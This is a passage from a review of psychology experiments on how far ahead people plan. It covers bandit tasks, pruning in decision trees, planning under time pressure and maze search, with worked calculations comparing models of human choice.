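The knowledge gradient rule can also lead to too much exploration. With five choices in total, it favours B, but working through the whole decision tree gives 3.11 points for starting with A and 3.09 for starting with B. The rule does not account for playing A now and trying B later. A player who explores is therefore not necessarily planning far ahead.

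### How people's choices compare with the models

Steyvers and colleagues gave 451 people 20 bandit problems, each with four machines and fifteen choices. The screen showed how many times each machine had won and lost. Participants' average rewards fell between those of random choice and optimal play, and overlapped considerably with both. To check whether a few early mistakes had ruined people's games, the researchers calculated what an optimal choice would have earned at each point that participants reached. The total was close to what optimal play would have earned from the start. Participants had apparently made many small mistakes and few that they could not recover from.

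The researchers then compared four models of each person's choices. "Win-stay lose-shift", which means repeating a choice after a win and usually switching after a loss, best fitted about half the participants. Most of the others split fairly evenly between optimal planning and choosing the machine with the best record so far, and very few seemed to be guessing. The optimal model allowed for different beliefs about how often the machines gave rewards, so participants could fit it even if they were too optimistic or pessimistic.

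Choosing the machine with the best record is a myopic rule because it ignores the number of choices left. Win-stay lose-shift is even simpler because it uses only the latest result. Participants who followed it could see the counts on the screen, so forgetting can't explain why they ignored them.

In *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, Zhang and Yu reanalysed the same choices. They combined several decision rules with either a belief that the machines' payoff rates stay fixed or a belief that they sometimes change, and tested each combination on games they had not used for fitting. The knowledge gradient rule with a belief in change performed best. According to the fitted model, people acted as if a machine's payoff rate had a 19% chance of changing at each step, even though the instructions had correctly said that the rates stayed fixed during a game.

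The result is weaker evidence of a short horizon than it may seem. When Zhang and Yu fitted the knowledge gradient rule to simulated optimal choices, it gave those choices an average probability of more than 90%, so the two strategies are hard to tell apart in this task. To save computing time, they also estimated the rate of change with the knowledge gradient rule and reused it for the optimal model, which might have done better with its own estimate. When they fitted each person separately, a third strategy, which usually chooses the machine that looks best and otherwise picks at random, did almost as well as the knowledge gradient. It predicted early choices better than the knowledge gradient did, but later choices less well.

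Hudja and Woods used a simpler task and reached a different conclusion. They gave 30 problems to each of 215 American college students. Depending on the version, a problem had two or three machines and lasted either exactly 25 draws or an average of 25, with a 96% chance of continuing after each draw. The version with two machines and a fixed end had 53 participants, and the other three had 54 each. Each win was worth 50 cents. The researchers told participants that all payoff rates were equally likely, which gave them the information they needed to work out the optimal strategy.

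The table shows how often people chose a machine that did not have the highest expected rate, and how often they chose the machine with the highest true rate.

| Version | Not the highest expected rate: optimal play | Not the highest expected rate: people | Highest true rate: optimal play | Highest true rate: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two machines, random end | 3% | 18% | 82% | 73% |
| Three machines, random end | 6% | 25% | 72% | 63% |
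| Two machines, 25 draws | 3% | 19% | 80% | 70% |
| Three machines, 25 draws | 6% | 30% | 69% | 59% |

People probably lost little money through these mistakes. With two machines, the payoff rates differ by a third on average. If people's additional mistakes were unrelated to the size of this difference, choosing the better machine 10 percentage points less often would reduce their winnings by 0.1 × ⅓ ≈ 0.033 wins per draw. That is less than one win, or about 40 cents, over 25 draws.

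People therefore seem to have explored too much, whereas a short horizon should make them explore too little. But they did not explore as an optimal player would. When two machines have the same expected rate, an optimal player prefers the less familiar one, except on the last draw, because it offers more information. In the versions with two machines, participants chose the less familiar machine less than 20% of the time if they had not just played it.

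Other studies disagree about whether people explore too much or too little. In a different bandit task, Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, found that people typically explored less than the theory predicted. Acuña and Schrater, in *Bayesian Modeling of Human Sequential Decision-Making on the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, list earlier experiments that found too little exploration, too much, or both.

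#### A bias towards the last machine

In their 2025 experiment, Hudja and Woods first fitted 14 strategies from earlier research to participants' choices. The best fit for most participants was either a version of win-stay lose-shift or reinforcement learning, in which people gradually adjust their estimate of a machine after each result. Under the win-stay model, people are always equally likely to switch after a loss, but participants became less likely to switch as a game went on, even those whom the model fitted best.

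People were also more likely to choose a machine if they had just played it, even when the machines' records were the same. The researchers added this bias, called choice inertia, to two of the models. One used reinforcement learning to value the machines, and the other used their expected payoffs on the next draw. In both, the player switches only if another machine looks better by a large enough margin. If that margin is about 0.15, for example, a player will usually stay with a machine valued at 0.60 even when another is valued at 0.70.

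These two models, neither of which involves any planning, best fitted 164 of the 215 participants, even after the researchers added strategies from outside the bandit literature. They also best fitted 43 of 59 people in a new experiment with shorter games.

Inertia can be mistaken for a short planning horizon, because a player who dislikes switching will leave unfamiliar machines untried. Inertia may also explain why participants so rarely chose the less familiar of two equally good machines, since Hudja and Woods counted cases where choosing it meant switching.

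Hudja and Woods did not test the knowledge gradient, so their results do not rule out limited planning. They also gave the myopic strategy a softmax version, in which errors are more common when the machines look similar, but tested the optimal strategy only with errors that were equally likely whatever the stakes. The optimal strategy might have fitted more people if it had also had a softmax version.

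### Changing the number of choices left

A more direct way to test whether people plan is to change only the number of choices they have left. Wilson, Geana and colleagues introduced a task that does this, the Horizon Task, in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). The "horizon" here is the number of free choices in the game, not a person's planning horizon.

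In the Horizon Task, players choose between two machines whose payoffs vary around different averages. The experimenter dictates the first four choices so that players start with the same information. Players then make either one free choice or six, and researchers compare the first free choice in the two kinds of game. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* uses the games with one free choice as a baseline for each person, because some people are drawn to uncertain options and others avoid them, regardless of how useful the information would be later.

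The first four choices also let researchers separate two types of exploration. In some games, players have tried one machine once and the other three times. Choosing the less familiar machine more often when six choices are left is directed exploration, since that machine provides more information. In other games, players have tried each machine twice, so both offer equal information. Choosing the machine with the lower average more often when six choices are left is random exploration.

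*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) found both types in a group of 65 people. Related tasks with more machines have given similar results. In *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, participants chose the machine with the best record less often and unfamiliar machines more often when they had more choices left. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* reports the same pattern in a game called Maggie's Farm.

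A myopic rule cannot explain these results, because it selects the same option however many choices remain. But the results don't show how far ahead people look. A player who considered only one later choice, or who followed the knowledge gradient rule, would also have a reason to explore more with six choices left than with one. To distinguish a planning horizon of two choices from a horizon of six, researchers would need to compare games with several numbers of remaining choices.

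Hudja and Woods found no significant difference in exploration between games with a fixed end and games with a random end once they compared the same rounds. This is weak evidence that people ignored how much of the game was left, because with two machines, even an optimal player would have explored in only 2% of choices in rounds 11 to 25 of the fixed-end games, compared with 4% in the random-end games. The Horizon Task is a better test because the number of remaining choices matters much more in it.

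Directed exploration is the clearer sign of planning, because when both machines are equally familiar, an optimal player chooses the one with the higher average, even with six choices left. The increase in random choices might be a simple way of exploring without calculating the value of information, or it might arise because people take less care over the first of six choices than over their only one. Wilson, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep exploration as a unifying account of explore-exploit behavior*, propose that both types of exploration come from a single process, in which people plan by randomly simulating what might happen.

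Two further findings connect exploration to planning, though neither is conclusive. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found a relationship between how people discount delayed rewards and how much they seek information. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* cites four studies in which people explored less under time pressure or while doing another demanding task. This would make sense if working out the value of information takes effort, but a second task could also have reduced exploration by interfering with memory.

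### Forgetting, pessimism and noise

People may also choose poorly in bandit tasks because they have the wrong beliefs about the machines. Even if they see every result correctly, they can start with mistaken expectations, forget results or give them the wrong weight. These limits of memory and inference can produce the same choices as a short planning horizon, or make a short horizon hard to detect from people's choices.

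#### Forgetting and a belief in change

In Zhang and Yu's model, a player who believes that payoff rates can change gives less weight to old results. Before each choice, the player combines what they have learned with their original expectations:

new belief = γ × (belief after the last result) + (1 − γ) × (original belief).

Here γ is the chance that a payoff rate stays the same from one step to the next, not a discount factor. With the fitted value of 0.81 and an initial expected payoff rate of 0.50, a machine that seemed to have a rate of 0.60 has an expected rate of 0.58 one step later. If the player leaves it alone for five steps, the expected rate falls to 0.53.

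A player who gradually forgot earlier results could also give more weight to recent ones. Zhang and Yu prefer to explain this weighting as a habit that is useful in a changing world. The experiment's design gives them some support, because participants could see each machine's total wins and losses and did not need to remember them. The totals did not show the order of the results, so giving more weight to recent ones required more memory than using the totals. Still, some people may have ignored the totals and relied on memory.

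Believing that payoff rates change also affects the value of information. If what a player learns soon goes out of date, it is less useful for distant choices, even to someone who plans to the end of the game, but the player has more reason to recheck machines. A researcher who assumes participants believe the rates are fixed could misinterpret either effect.

*Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World* (Guo and Yu, 2021) reanalysed the choices of 21 people who had played a game with three machines, which began with a series of dictated choices. A model that let estimates drift back towards a central value fitted better than models without this drift. It also attributed much more of people's exploration to a preference for uncertain options. When people had tried the machines an unequal number of times, the model attributed more than half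 of their first free choices to this preference. A researcher using a less suitable model of learning could therefore wrongly conclude that people had little interest in information.

Acuña and Schrater modelled limited memory and a short horizon together. They fitted several models to 18,098 choices made by only five graduate students. In one of the best-fitting models, the player remembers the last four results from a machine and looks three steps ahead. A model with no planning, which gives more weight to recent rewards, did about as well. The planning model scored slightly better on a measure that penalises additional parameters (24,097 against 24,153), but the simpler model was slightly better at predicting choices not used for fitting (an error of 12,021 against 12,026). The estimate of three steps is therefore not good evidence that the students planned three steps ahead.

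#### Low expectations

Someone who expects most machines to be poor has less reason to try a new one. Guo and Yu (2018), in *Why so gloomy?*, studied such expectations in 107 students. Each student played 200 games, making fifteen choices among four machines in each game. The average payoff rate was 67% in half the games and 33% in the rest, and the rates varied either a little or a lot between machines. Before each set of games, participants read a description of the conditions and saw sample results.

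After each game, 32 of the participants estimated the payoff rates of any machines they had never tried. Their estimates were too low in all four conditions except the one where payoff rates were low and varied little. The average estimates did not differ significantly between conditions, so participants seem to have made little use of what the researchers had told them.

Pessimism can make a partly myopic player look completely myopic. Suppose the player in the earlier example expects machines to pay only a third of the time, and gives this expectation the same weight as having seen one win and two losses on each machine. After two wins and one loss on A, its expected rate is 3/6 = 0.50, while B's is 0.33. A win on B would raise its rate only to 2/4 = 0.50, which is no better than A's. Under the knowledge gradient rule, trying B therefore has no value as information, so the player chooses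 A however many choices are left.

Low expectations need not reduce rewards much. The participants earned only slightly less than an optimal player would have. In Guo and Yu's simulations, low expectations increased rewards for players who wrongly believed that payoff rates could change and who chose according to a softmax rule. One mistake may therefore partly compensate for others, and correcting people's expectations would not necessarily improve their results.

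#### Noise in learning

A player may also make random errors when updating an estimate. We can model these errors by adding a random number to the estimate after each result in the learning rule from the previous section. As with noisy cost estimates in the maze, the player will sometimes choose the worse option. This looks like exploration to an observer, even though the player did not choose that option to learn about it.

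Learning noise differs from randomness in choice because its effects last. If the learning rate is 0.2, four fifths of an error in a value estimate remains after the next update, so one bad update can lead to several poor choices in a row. In a softmax model, the randomness in each choice is independent of the last. If the model is fitted to a player with noisy learning, it may account for the average number of poor choices but not for why they come in runs.

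To test how much of the variation in people's choices is random, Wang and Wilson gave people the same Horizon Task games twice without telling them. People would make the same choice both times if an unknown but fixed rule explained the variation, whereas their two choices would be independent if the variation was entirely random. If the choices were independent, someone who chose the machine with the lower average 30% of the time would make different choices in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the repeated pairs.

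The results fell between these two predictions. Wang and Wilson estimate that what people saw in the game determined at least 14% of the variation. Up to 86% could be random, although some might come from other causes that differed between the two games, such as mood. The random part could arise while people are learning from the first four results or while they are choosing, and repeating the games does not distinguish between the two. Both parts increased by a similar proportion when people had more choices left. Variation in the Horizon Task therefore depends on how useful exploration is, and is not just a fixed amount of error.

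Noisy learning can also make a short planning horizon harder to detect. A completely myopic player whose estimates are noisy will sometimes try the machine that should look worse. This may partly explain why people in Hudja and Woods's experiment explored more than an optimal player would, even though the models that best fit their choices involved no planning ahead.

### What bandit tasks can show about perception

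Most of these experiments demand very little of participants' perception. In Steyvers and colleagues' task, each choice led to a win or a loss, and bars on the screen showed the totals. Hudja and Woods displayed the number of winning and losing tickets from each machine. Participants had to decide what the counts implied, but they were unlikely to misread them.

Acuña and Schrater suggest that people perceive rewards with some noise, because a model with bell-shaped beliefs about rewards fitted the data better than one designed for wins and losses. But each machine showed its average payoff as a number, and its colour changed as the average rose or fell. Imprecise memory or inaccurate updating of beliefs could have produced the same result.

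To test perception directly, an experimenter could show the same payoffs as clear numbers in some games and as brief flashes of dots in others, with the same number of choices left. If people chose worse with dots, the experimenter could attribute the difference to perception, unless the dots also made the payoffs harder to remember.

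## Experiments with short decision trees

People may choose badly in bandit tasks because they misjudge the machines' payoffs. To study planning more directly, researchers give people a small decision tree in which every payoff is visible or already familiar. Mistakes are then more likely to come from planning, although people can still forget payoffs they have learned.

### Puzzles that need more steps

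The Tower of London is a planning puzzle in which the player rearranges coloured balls on three pegs to match a picture in as few moves as possible. In the "one-touch" version, the player works out the number of moves without moving a ball. People make more errors on problems that need more moves. Huys and colleagues cite studies in which people with depression fell further behind others as the problems became harder, and spent more and more time on them without choosing any better.

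More errors on longer problems do not by themselves show that people have a short planning horizon. A player with a 95% chance of getting each step right will solve 90% of two-move problems but only 77% of five-move problems, even if nothing prevents them from looking five moves ahead. A fixed planning depth should instead cause a sudden drop in performance once problems exceed that depth.

Longer problems also tend to be harder in other ways, such as having more positions to remember. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, performance on the gem-collecting puzzles depended on the planning depth a puzzle required and, independently, on the puzzle's level, which determined the map's size and the number of gems.

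### Stopping at a large loss

The *Bonsai Trees* experiment of Huys and colleagues tested whether people stop planning at particular places in the tree. Its 46 participants moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. From any given box, each button always led to the same next box, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. One move won 140 pence, three lost a large amount, and the rest won or lost 20 pence. The large loss was 140 pence for 15 participants, 100 for 16 and 70 for 15. Participants started each round in a random box and had to make two to eight moves, so there were up to 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences.

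Before the main task, participants had to reach a target box in nine out of ten attempts to show that they knew where the buttons led. They learned the payoffs by playing. The researchers ignored the first 24 rounds and analysed the next 24. Symbols below each box showed which payoffs were available from it, but not which button gave which payoff. In half the cases, participants had to enter their last two to four moves together, so they could not wait for the result of one move before planning the next.

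The cost of avoiding the large loss depended on its size. In one three-move problem, participants could take the large loss, lose another 20 pence and then win 140, or they could avoid the large loss and instead lose 20, win 20 and lose 20.

| Large loss | Total if they take it | Total if they avoid it | Cost of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 pence | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 pence | 20 | −20 | 40 |
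| 70 pence | 50 | −20 | 70 |

Participants in the 140-pence group reliably avoided the loss, and avoiding it cost them nothing. Those in the 70-pence group could accept the loss when the problem had only three moves. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, these participants tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain that followed it.

#### Two discount factors

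The researchers fitted their pruning model, which multiplies the value of what follows by γ_S after a large loss and by γ_G after any other move. Each is the chance that the player continues to look ahead. (Huys and colleagues use the same symbols for the chance of stopping.)

The fitted γ_S was lower than γ_G for 40 of the 46 participants, so they stopped more often after large losses. The model with two discount factors did better than a model with one, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. The researchers found no difference in pruning between the three groups, although it cost the 70-pence group the most money and the 140-pence group nothing. They concluded that pruning is an automatic reaction to a large loss and that people do not adjust it to suit the situation.

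A player who stops searching at large losses can still accept one on the first move. In one four-move problem, participants in the 70-pence group had two best routes, each with a total payoff of 30. One had payoffs of −70, −20, +140 and −20, and the other had −20, −20, −70 and +140. Participants preferred the route with the early loss.

The model can explain this preference. If γ_G is 0.9 and γ_S is 0.6, for example, the route with the early loss has a value of

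−70 + 0.6 × [−20 + 0.9 × (140 − 0.9 × 20)] = −16.1.

The route with the late loss has a value of

−20 + 0.9 × [−20 + 0.9 × (−70 + 0.6 × 140)] = −26.7.

When the large loss comes early, the gain comes sooner, and the small losses count for less because they come after the large one. However, the model does not obviously explain why people accepted the loss in a three-move problem but avoided it at the end of a five-move problem. In the model, a move's value depends only on the moves that remain, and these were the same in both cases.

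#### Other explanations for the mistakes

Loss aversion could also lead people to avoid the large loss. When the researchers used the model to estimate how much each payoff mattered to people, the large loss counted for about 1.4 times as much as the large gain, relative to their sizes. Adding pruning still improved this model, but adding loss aversion to the best pruning model did not help enough to justify the extra parameters.

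Participants also made a mistake that a short horizon cannot explain. From one box, they could either win 20 pence or lose 20 pence by moving to a box where the next move could win them 140 pence. With two or more moves left, the small loss was worth taking to reach the large gain. With only one move left, they could no longer collect the gain, but they still chose the small loss about 40% of the time. A player who considered only the next move would have taken the 20 pence. Huys and colleagues explain the error as an attraction to places where people have won money before.

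The best model, which combined pruning with this attraction, correctly predicted 91% of choices, compared with 77% for a model that always looked ahead to the end. These figures probably overstate how well the models would predict new choices, because the researchers tested the models on the same choices they used to fit them.

In *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 30 people with depression and 31 without. Participants again stopped looking ahead more often after large losses, with an estimated probability of about 60%. When eight moves remained, a model that assumed they looked ahead to the end predicted their next choice no better than chance, while the pruning model predicted it about as well as when fewer moves remained.

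But this experiment used only the 140-pence loss, so it could not confirm that people prune when it costs them money. The estimates of how people weigh gains and losses also changed. The large gain now seemed to matter about three times as much as the large loss, the opposite of loss aversion. Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that pruning and a taste for risk are hard to separate in this task. They also found no relationship between pruning and depression, although the 2012 study had found more pruning in healthy people with mild depressive symptoms.

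Pruning could also be part of a more flexible strategy. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model that plans further ahead where more planning seems most likely to improve the choice, and say that it reproduces the effect of payoff size on where people look in the Huys task. A large loss makes a route less promising, so it may make sense to spend less time thinking about what follows. The main evidence against this explanation is that people in the 2012 experiment did not seem to prune less when pruning reduced their total payoff by more.

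### Dividing a problem and reusing old plans

People can also make planning easier by dividing a long problem into shorter ones. *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015) found that people did this in a similar task with six locations, a large gain of 140 points and large losses of 70. A five-move problem has 2⁵ = 32 sequences, but someone who plans the first three moves and then the last two needs to consider only 2³ + 2² = 12.

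This saving can lead to a slightly worse choice. *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015) discusses a five-move problem from the experiment. The best route earns 70 points, but people most often chose one that earns 60.

| Route | Up to the first large gain | Remaining moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | −70 + 140 = 70 | −70 − 70 + 140 = 0 | 70 |
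| Most common | −20 − 20 + 140 = 100 | −20 − 20 = −40 | 60 |

People usually divided problems at the large gain. Someone who plans only as far as the first large gain will compare 100 on one route with 70 on the other and choose the 100, although that route is worse overall. Pruning leads to the same choice, because the optimal route begins with a large loss. Impulsively heading for the large gain would instead favor the optimal route, which reaches it one move sooner.

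According to Daniel and colleagues, people divided the problems in a way that saved nearly as much calculation as possible while still allowing them to find the best route. But the large gain was an obvious place to divide a problem, and it is less clear how well people would do without one. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023) describes a large experiment on this question. A model in which people choose subgoals to make planning easier predicted their choices well.

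Participants in the 2015 experiment also reused sequences of moves. Different people came to favour different sequences, depending on their early experience with the task. This reuse makes planning depth harder to estimate, because someone who repeats a familiar four-move sequence may seem to be planning four steps ahead even if they considered no alternatives.

The race game shows how learning can replace looking ahead. In one version, two players take turns moving a shared counter forward one, two or three spaces, and whoever reaches space 15 wins. A player who leaves the counter on 11 can always win, because the opponent can only reach 12, 13 or 14. Likewise, a player who reaches 7 can get to 11, and a player who reaches 3 can get to 7, so the first player should start by moving three spaces.

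To find the winning first move by looking forward from the start, a player would need to consider up to seven moves. But a player who works backwards can find the winning spaces one at a time and then only has to remember them. Someone who misses the winning first move in an early game may therefore find it later without being able to look any further ahead. Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010), in *Experience and Insight in the Race Game*, used games of this type to study how people learn to reason back from the end.

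### Planning under time pressure

In the Huys experiments, participants had to remember where each button led and what each move was worth. Snider, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, put all this information on the screen. Rows of disks scrolled down a touchscreen, and participants collected points by touching one disk in each row. After each touch, they could choose only between the two nearest disks in the row above, so an early choice could put a valuable disk out of reach. Disks were worth between 1 and 81 points, in proportion to their area.

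Each problem had 12 rows, with up to seven visible at once. The disks moved at either 63 or 189 millimetres per second, and the penalty for missing a disk was either 1 or 50 points. The researchers arranged the disks so that players with different planning depths would take different routes as often as possible. Only six people took part, including two of the paper's authors, and all of them practised on an earlier day.

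#### Estimating how far people looked

Snider and colleagues compared participants with simulated players that differed in two ways. One was planning depth, d, the number of rows the player considered. The other was the recalculation period, r, the number of moves the player made before planning again. A player with d = 5 and r = 3, for example, plans five moves, makes three of them and then plans again.

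The researchers estimated planning depth by comparing total points and by comparing individual moves. They also did a stricter analysis using only moves that matched a single planning depth.

| Method | Slow disks | Fast disks |
|---|---|---|
| Points, with a new plan after every move | 4 | 2 |
| Points, with less frequent planning | 5 | 3 |
| All matching moves | 5.0 ± 1.8 | 3.5 ± 1.5 |
| Moves that matched only one depth | 3.3 ± 0.3 | 2.8 ± 0.4 |

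All of the methods suggest that people looked less far ahead when they had less time, but their estimates of the difference vary. Response times provide some further support, since participants began to respond faster near the end of a problem, at about the point where the number of remaining rows fell below their estimated planning depth. This makes sense if they had fewer possibilities left to consider.

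#### Depth, frequency and precision

The researchers concluded that people trade depth against how often they make a new plan. If a player considers every possible route separately, the average number of calculations per move is

(d + 1) × 2ᵈ / r.

Looking two rows ahead and planning again after every move takes 3 × 4 = 12 calculations per move. Looking three rows ahead and planning again after every third move takes 4 × 8/3, or about 11. The combinations of planning depth and replanning frequency that matched participants' scores well need about 12 calculations per move when the disks were fast and about 48 when they were slow. A method that saves work when two routes lead to the same disk matched the scores less well.

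This is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it may seem. A simulated player earns more by looking further ahead and less by planning less often, so frequent shallow planning can produce the same score as less frequent, deeper planning, even if every participant used only one of these strategies. In a comparison of individual moves, simulated players that made a new plan after every move were usually the best match in the middle rows.

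Participants seemed to track the values of the disks precisely, even under time pressure. Suppose one route has two disks worth 64 points each, while another has disks worth 1 and 81. A player who looks only for the largest disks will take the second route and earn 82 points instead of 128. Snider and colleagues simulated this strategy and a similar one that avoids small disks. Neither explained participants' choices as well as a model that used the true values. Participants appeared to use nearly all the differences in size, including some that changed the total by only a few per cent.

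Participants in the disk task therefore showed no sign of pruning, unlike those in the Huys experiments. Snider and colleagues suggest that people may be able to take in many visible rewards at once, whereas participants in the Huys task had to recall what they had learned. The disk task also had no large losses in the middle of good routes. Even the smallest disk earned a point, and the penalties were for touching the screen in the wrong place. The two results are compatible if people prune only when they imagine something bad.

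The task does not completely separate planning from perception, because participants had to judge the areas of the disks. Snider and colleagues propose showing the values as numerals, which would reduce this problem and show whether people can look as far ahead when they have to add numbers.

People also looked less far ahead under time pressure in the three-stage task of Keramati and colleagues. In their model, a player who stops planning earlier relies more on learned values, so time pressure makes choices look more habitual. People had less opportunity to rely on learned values in the disk problems because the values changed from one problem to the next.

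### Planning when the plan may fail

If chance can interfere with a plan, some of the effort spent on making it may be wasted. If each of three moves has its expected result 90% of the time, the whole plan will work out as expected 0.9³ = 73% of the time. If each move has its expected result only half the time, this falls to 12.5%.

People can save effort by planning only for the most likely results. In the spaceship game that Sass and colleagues studied, the less reliable action reached its target either 90% or 50% of the time. People tended to ignore the unlikely results and planned fewer steps ahead than they could have. They also gave uncertain outcomes less weight than their probabilities justified, which is a separate error because it can happen even when someone thinks a plan through to the end. Older adults planned less deeply than younger adults and discounted uncertain outcomes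 more, but the researchers found no clear age difference in the pruning of unlikely results.

People who ignore an unlikely result when planning have to make a new plan if it happens. In *Anticipated replanning costs influence resource-rational adaptation of planning depth in probabilistic environments*, Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to higher replanning costs. People initially planned less deeply when these costs were high than when they were low, although thinking further ahead might have prepared them better.

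The researchers explain this as an attempt to limit the total effort of planning. People who expect a new plan to take a lot of effort later can compensate by putting less into the first one. This fits the resource-rational view that people make the best use of limited thinking, given the effort it takes. It also means that how far ahead people plan may depend on what they expect to have to do later, even if the first choice is equally difficult.

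*Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* reports a related result for three types of uncertainty: how reliable the environment was, how much it changed and how much control people had over it. As uncertainty increased, people's choices depended less on the precise differences in value that the model calculated. The paper interprets this as a deliberate simplification, because precise comparisons are less useful when results are unpredictable. But people might also have found the values harder to estimate, which would affect their choices similarly.

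### Planning with the wrong model of the task

The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, tests whether people plan or just repeat what has worked before. The player makes two choices, and the first usually leads to one situation but sometimes to another. As in the three-stage task of Keramati and colleagues, habit and planning lead to different choices when a reward follows an unusual result of the first choice. A player acting from habit repeats that first choice, while a player who plans switches. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that people's choices in the original study were a mixture of habit and planning.

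However, a player who plans may also repeat the first choice if they misunderstand the task. For example, they may think the unusual result means the options have swapped, so the option they just chose will now usually lead to the reward. Given that belief, choosing it again is the correct plan. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe research that makes this general objection. They also cite the opposite objection, that more sophisticated learning from past rewards can produce choices that look like planning.

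A poor choice in the two-step task is weak evidence of a short planning horizon, partly because the chances of reward change over time and people have to keep learning as they play. The training that Huys and colleagues required before their main task showed that participants knew where each move led, but not that they remembered every payoff. Some of the participants' errors in long problems may therefore have come from forgetting payoffs.

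### The limits of small trees

A small decision tree limits how much planning researchers can detect. The spaceship game had three moves per round, so estimated planning depth could not exceed three. The disk task had more rows than people seemed to plan for, but they could see only seven at once and had to choose quickly. The estimates of two to five rows apply to those conditions, and people might look further ahead with more time.

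Most of these tasks also offer only two options at each step, so someone who can consider 256 sequences can look eight moves ahead. In a chess position with 30 legal moves for each side, looking just two moves ahead means considering 900 sequences.

Kuperwajs and colleagues argue that simple tasks have helped researchers build precise models of planning. Their simplicity also removes many opportunities for perceptual errors. If people see a plus sign for a small gain and two plus signs for a large one, they have little reason to misread the payoff, and there is no complicated pattern to overlook. These experiments can show that people make planning errors when perception is easy, but not which type of error matters more when both planning and perception are difficult.

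## Experiments with mazes and block towers

Someone searching a maze for an exit has to plan a route and judge distances and room sizes, so limits in either planning or perception could send them to the wrong room first. Kryven and colleagues used their maze task to compare the two explanations, and concluded that a limited planning horizon best explained people's mistakes. Their experiments give good evidence that people plan ahead, but weaker evidence that a short horizon causes their mistakes.

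### Searching for a hidden exit

Participants saw each maze from above, including its walls, corridors and black tiles. They moved by clicking on a neighbouring tile. When a room came into the character's line of sight, all its black tiles disappeared at once, revealing the exit as a red tile if it was there. The rules were the same as in the earlier two-room example, and participants had to pass a quiz on them before starting. Because they could see the layout throughout, they could in principle plan the whole search before moving.

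The researchers treated each choice of which room to visit next as one decision, and compared seven planners with seven one-step rules. The planners were the optimal model, a discounted model, a probability-weighted model, a model with both discounting and probability weighting, versions of the optimal and discounted models with distorted numbers, and a model that samples only part of the decision tree. Three of the one-step rules were to choose the nearest room, the largest room, or a compromise between distance and size. Three more were the same rules with distorted numbers, and the last was to choose at random. In the models with distorted numbers, the player could misjudge both the number of steps between rooms and the number of tiles.

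### A preference for nearby rooms

The first experiment had 116 participants and 40 mazes. In 23 of the mazes, participants simply chose between two rooms, the larger of which was further away. In pilot studies, people had gone to nearby rooms more often than the optimal model predicted, so the researchers designed these mazes to make starting with the larger room at least as good as starting with the smaller one. Only the nearer room could therefore be a mistake to visit first.

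The discounted model's held-out log-likelihood was 764 units higher than the optimal model's. Participants made about 51.5 decisions each, so the difference is about 0.13 per decision, and the discounted model typically gave people's actual choices a probability about 14% higher than the optimal model did. Its log-likelihood was only 47 units higher than that of the best one-step rule, the compromise between distance and size with distorted numbers. That is a difference of less than 1% per decision. Kryven and colleagues attribute this small gap to the many two-room mazes, where there is little to plan.

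They also compared the models' predictions with the proportion of people who made each first choice. The correlation was 0.81 for the model of discounting with distorted numbers and 0.49 for the optimal model. Planning again had only a small advantage over the best one-step rule (the 95% confidence interval for the difference in correlation was 0.01 to 0.2).

The mistakes made people's routes somewhat longer. In *Adventures of human planners in Maze Search Task*, Kryven, Yu and colleagues analysed what appears to be the same experiment and found that people took an average of 458.8 steps over the 40 mazes, 11% more than the optimal 413.6. Always going to the room with the most tiles, a rule that involves no planning, would have taken 436.6 steps, and most participants did worse than this. About half of them said they had prioritised the closest room.

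Discounting, probability weighting and underestimating the size of a large room can all lead a player to choose the nearer room, as in the earlier two-room calculation. A preference for nearby rooms is therefore not enough to show that a player has a short planning horizon.

### Two rooms that differ in shape

To separate these explanations, the researchers included a maze with two rooms of six tiles each, both five steps from the start. One room was compact, so the exit would be at most two steps away once the player saw it. The other was long, so the exit could be six steps away.

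As in the earlier example with a compact and a long room, discounting favours the compact room and probability weighting favours neither. To find the size of the preference, let s be the number of steps from the start to either room, and d the number of steps between the rooms. Let a be the average number of steps to the exit in the compact room once the player has seen it, and b the average in the long room. Each room has half the tiles, so the discounted costs are

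compact room first: s + ½a + ½γ(d + b)

long room first: s + ½b + ½γ(d + a).

Subtracting the first from the second gives

½(1 − γ)(b − a).

The distances s and d cancel out, so the size of the preference depends only on the discount factor and the difference between a and b.

The researchers showed participants this maze twice, once rotated. 71% of participants chose the compact room first in one version and 68% did in the other, both well above chance. Kryven and colleagues say that only discounting can explain this preference.

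Discounting explains the direction of the preference more easily than its size. In the *Adventures* analysis, the median discount factor was 0.88 and the median softmax temperature was 0.95. If a and b differ by two steps, the model's values for the two rooms differ by only 0.12 steps, and it predicts that 53% of people will start with the compact room. A difference of five steps would raise the prediction only to 58%. Some people may discount much more strongly than the median, which would raise the average percentage. At the same temperature and with a two-step difference, a player who ignored everything after the first room would choose the compact room 74% of the time.

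That player is also following a one-step rule. None of the seven rules in the study uses the distance to the exit inside a room, so the result does not rule out a one-step rule that does.

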